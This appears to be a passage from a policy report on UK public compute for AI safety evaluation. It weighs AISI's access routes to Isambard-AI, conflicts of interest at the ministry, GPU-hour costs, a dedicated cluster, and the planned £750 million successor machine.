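The routes below come from *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), the *AI open access call* (2026) and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

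| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | Universities, companies and other organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized companies |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Larger research teams and partnerships |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Universities, companies and public bodies |

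AISI's 46,080-hour test would be too big for the two smaller routes and slightly too small for the two larger ones. AISI could easily ask for a few thousand more hours, but shortening the wait for access would be harder. UKRI aims to give successful Gateway applicants access about a month after they apply. The open access call closed on 17 July, and no project could start before 24 August.

The open access call would also have required AISI to describe its test to competitors for the same computing time, who might have included AI companies, because applicants had to review up to five of one another's proposals. AISI's chances of getting time would have been uncertain, because the call prioritised scientific fields such as fusion, materials and medical research, and UKRI planned to choose partly at random among the proposals that reviewers rated highly enough.

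An earlier pilot came closer to what an evaluator needs. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) listed defence and national security among its four priorities. It was open to public research bodies, which had a week to apply, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals quickly.

Since none of these routes is fast and private enough for a test before a model's release, AISI needs the separate share that ministers promised it in 2025. It might also benefit from the *AI open access call*, which allows UKRI and BIST to pause ordinary projects for "urgent national requirements". A dangerous new model could well qualify. A cloud company would be unlikely to delay its other customers' work for AISI, but the government can pause other projects on Isambard-AI if it agrees that the test is urgent.

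### Whether the ministry is a neutral allocator

The ministry that helps decide who uses Isambard-AI also wants Britain's AI industry to grow. Staff reviewing a Gateway application ask whether it supports the government's industrial strategy or other policies. Government guidance on the AIRR calls public computing crucial to its "growth agenda". AISI was part of DSIT, so one ministry may now oversee the institute, the supercomputer and much of industrial policy.

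The conflict of interest would be greatest if AISI tested a model from a British start-up in the Sovereign AI programme. The University of Bristol says these "portfolio companies" get time on Isambard-AI as part of their funding packages. The state would then be funding the developer, supplying the machine and running the test. Amazon is in a similar position when AISI tests Claude on AWS.

The ministry has less reason to protect an American developer. It may want OpenAI or Anthropic to invest in Britain, but it does not earn money from their subscriptions. Ministers also answer to Parliament and would take much of the blame if AISI missed a serious danger.

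A shortage of GPUs is more likely to cause trouble than deliberate interference is. Sovereign AI companies have already asked for more GPU-hours than Isambard-AI can supply in a year, and a minister under pressure to help them might cut AISI's share. The government could make this harder by publishing the size of the share and announcing any cut. AISI would also have to control how it used its time, so that the ministry could not refuse a particular test.

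### What an owned GPU-hour costs

In 2023 the government promised £225 million for Isambard-AI. This probably covers the hardware and its site but not the running costs, because the paper *Isambard-AI* puts the machine at over £200 million, including its modular data centre, power supply and cooling. Running costs, mainly electricity and then staff, bring the total to over £300 million for an expected five to six years of service.

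The cost of each GPU-hour that somebody uses is:

(hardware and site + power + staff) ÷ (GPUs × hours in a year × years × utilisation)

If the machine lasts five years and its GPUs work every available hour (100% utilisation), each GPU-hour costs £300 million ÷ (5,448 × 8,760 × 5 × 1), or £1.26. Over six years, the cost falls to £1.05. At a more realistic 80% utilisation, the figures are £1.57 and £1.31. All four are probably a little low, because the designers gave both totals as minimums and wrote before the full machine existed.

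At £1.57 an hour, AISI's 64-GPU test would cost the public about £72,000.

Owning is cheaper than renting when utilisation exceeds the full-use cost divided by the rental price. Because discounts are private and prices change quickly, the table gives the break-even utilisation for a range of assumed rental prices.

| Rental price per GPU-hour | Break-even utilisation, five-year life | Break-even utilisation, six-year life |
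|---|---|---|
| £1.50 | 84% | 70% |
| £2.00 | 63% | 52% |
| £3.00 | 42% | 35% |
| £4.00 | 31% | 26% |

A busy national supercomputer should cost less per GPU-hour than most of these prices, but GPUs that an institute bought only for its own tests probably would not. The institute in the earlier example needs 500 GPUs for two weeks four times a year, so it would use its own GPUs about 15% of the time. Even if it bought and ran them as cheaply as Bristol does, each GPU-hour it used would cost £7 to £8.

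In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), Russell Wald said Stanford's research had found a much larger saving, sevenfold, from using federal computers "under continuous use" instead of paying for commercial cloud credits. He did not specify the chips or prices behind this figure. For Isambard-AI to save as much, a comparable rented GPU would have to cost almost £9 an hour, which is probably well above what a large customer pays.

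Stanford's sevenfold saving from owning GPUs would disappear if an institute used them only one-seventh of the time, or about 14%. The finding therefore supports large shared machines much more than it supports buying hardware for one evaluator.

Cost should not decide whether AISI uses Isambard-AI. If renting cost £3 per GPU-hour, using Isambard-AI for the 64-GPU test would save about £66,000. Having an engineer spend several months adapting AISI's sandboxes to Arm chips could cost about as much, though AISI would pay for most of that work only once.

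### A small cluster of AISI's own

AISI could instead have a small cluster to itself. Isambard-AI costs about £55,000 per GPU over its lifetime, including power and staff. At that rate, 128 GPUs, enough to run two 64-GPU tests at once, would cost £7 million. A small buyer would pay more per GPU, but even at double the cost the cluster would take only about an eighth of the extra £120 million that AISI received in the October 2026 budget.

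AISI could choose x86 processors, run virtual machines and leave a model server on for a month. It could disconnect the cluster from the internet during dangerous tests and allow only staff with security clearance to use it. Between urgent tests, it could use the GPUs for fine-tuning and research, which would raise utilisation well above 15%.

The cluster would still be too small for the busiest weeks, and AISI would need people to look after it. BriCS planned for around 20 administrators across its machines. A small cluster needs fewer, but somebody has to be available at night and at weekends whether it has 128 GPUs or 5,000.

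Part of Isambard-AI could also serve as a dedicated cluster. BriCS describes phase 1, with 168 GPUs, as a separate machine from the much larger phase 2. The government could reserve phase 1 for AISI without buying anything. AISI would then have GPUs that were always available, though it would still have to deal with Arm chips and might still depend on the shared login service.

Phase 1 also shows how quickly a small machine can be installed when the site is ready. Its modular data centre arrived in Bristol in pieces on 11 March 2024, and the supercomputer inside was running 15 days later.

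AISI could sensibly build sandboxes and run its most secret tests on a small x86 cluster, use Isambard-AI for fine-tuning and for models that need many GPUs, and rent compute only when both were full. This would cost more than relying on Isambard-AI alone, but AISI would not have to run every kind of test on hardware that suits only some of them.

### Ageing hardware and the £750 million successor

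The full Isambard-AI opened in August 2025, so a service life of five to six years would end in 2030 or 2031. Other machines may leave the AIRR sooner. Dawn, with its 1,024 Intel GPUs, came online in early 2024, and UKRI replaced it with Zenith on the Gateway route in October 2026. Zenith uses AMD chips, so an evaluator that had tuned its software for Dawn would have had to adapt it after less than three years.

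The case for owning a supercomputer also weakens as its chips age. If a new GPU does twice as much work in an hour, paying £1.26 an hour for one of Isambard-AI's GPUs is equivalent to paying £2.52 an hour for the new one. A cloud customer can switch to the newer chip when its contract allows, but the owner has already paid for the old one.

The planned £750 million supercomputer should suit evaluators better than Isambard-AI does, because DSIT wants it to handle large-scale inference and AI agents. DSIT set aside £150 million for new types of inference chip, £250 million for more specialised hardware, and £350 million for established chips, the data centre and related infrastructure. The £750 million may not include running costs.

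New types of chip could cause problems in the week of a model's release. Developers of open-weight models usually get their software working on Nvidia's chips first, and a less common chip may need weeks of work before it runs the model properly. The model may also give slightly different answers on that chip. AISI would have to check its scores against the developer's published results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or run urgent tests on the established chips.

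DSIT said in July 2026 that it would adapt the machine's requirements as needs changed, so AISI may still be able to influence the design. AISI could ask for x86 nodes that run virtual machines, a separate secure area and a permanent reservation. DSIT's invitation to potential hosts does not mention AISI or any of these requirements. It says that DSIT will keep control of the access policy, so AISI would depend on the same allocator as it does in Bristol.
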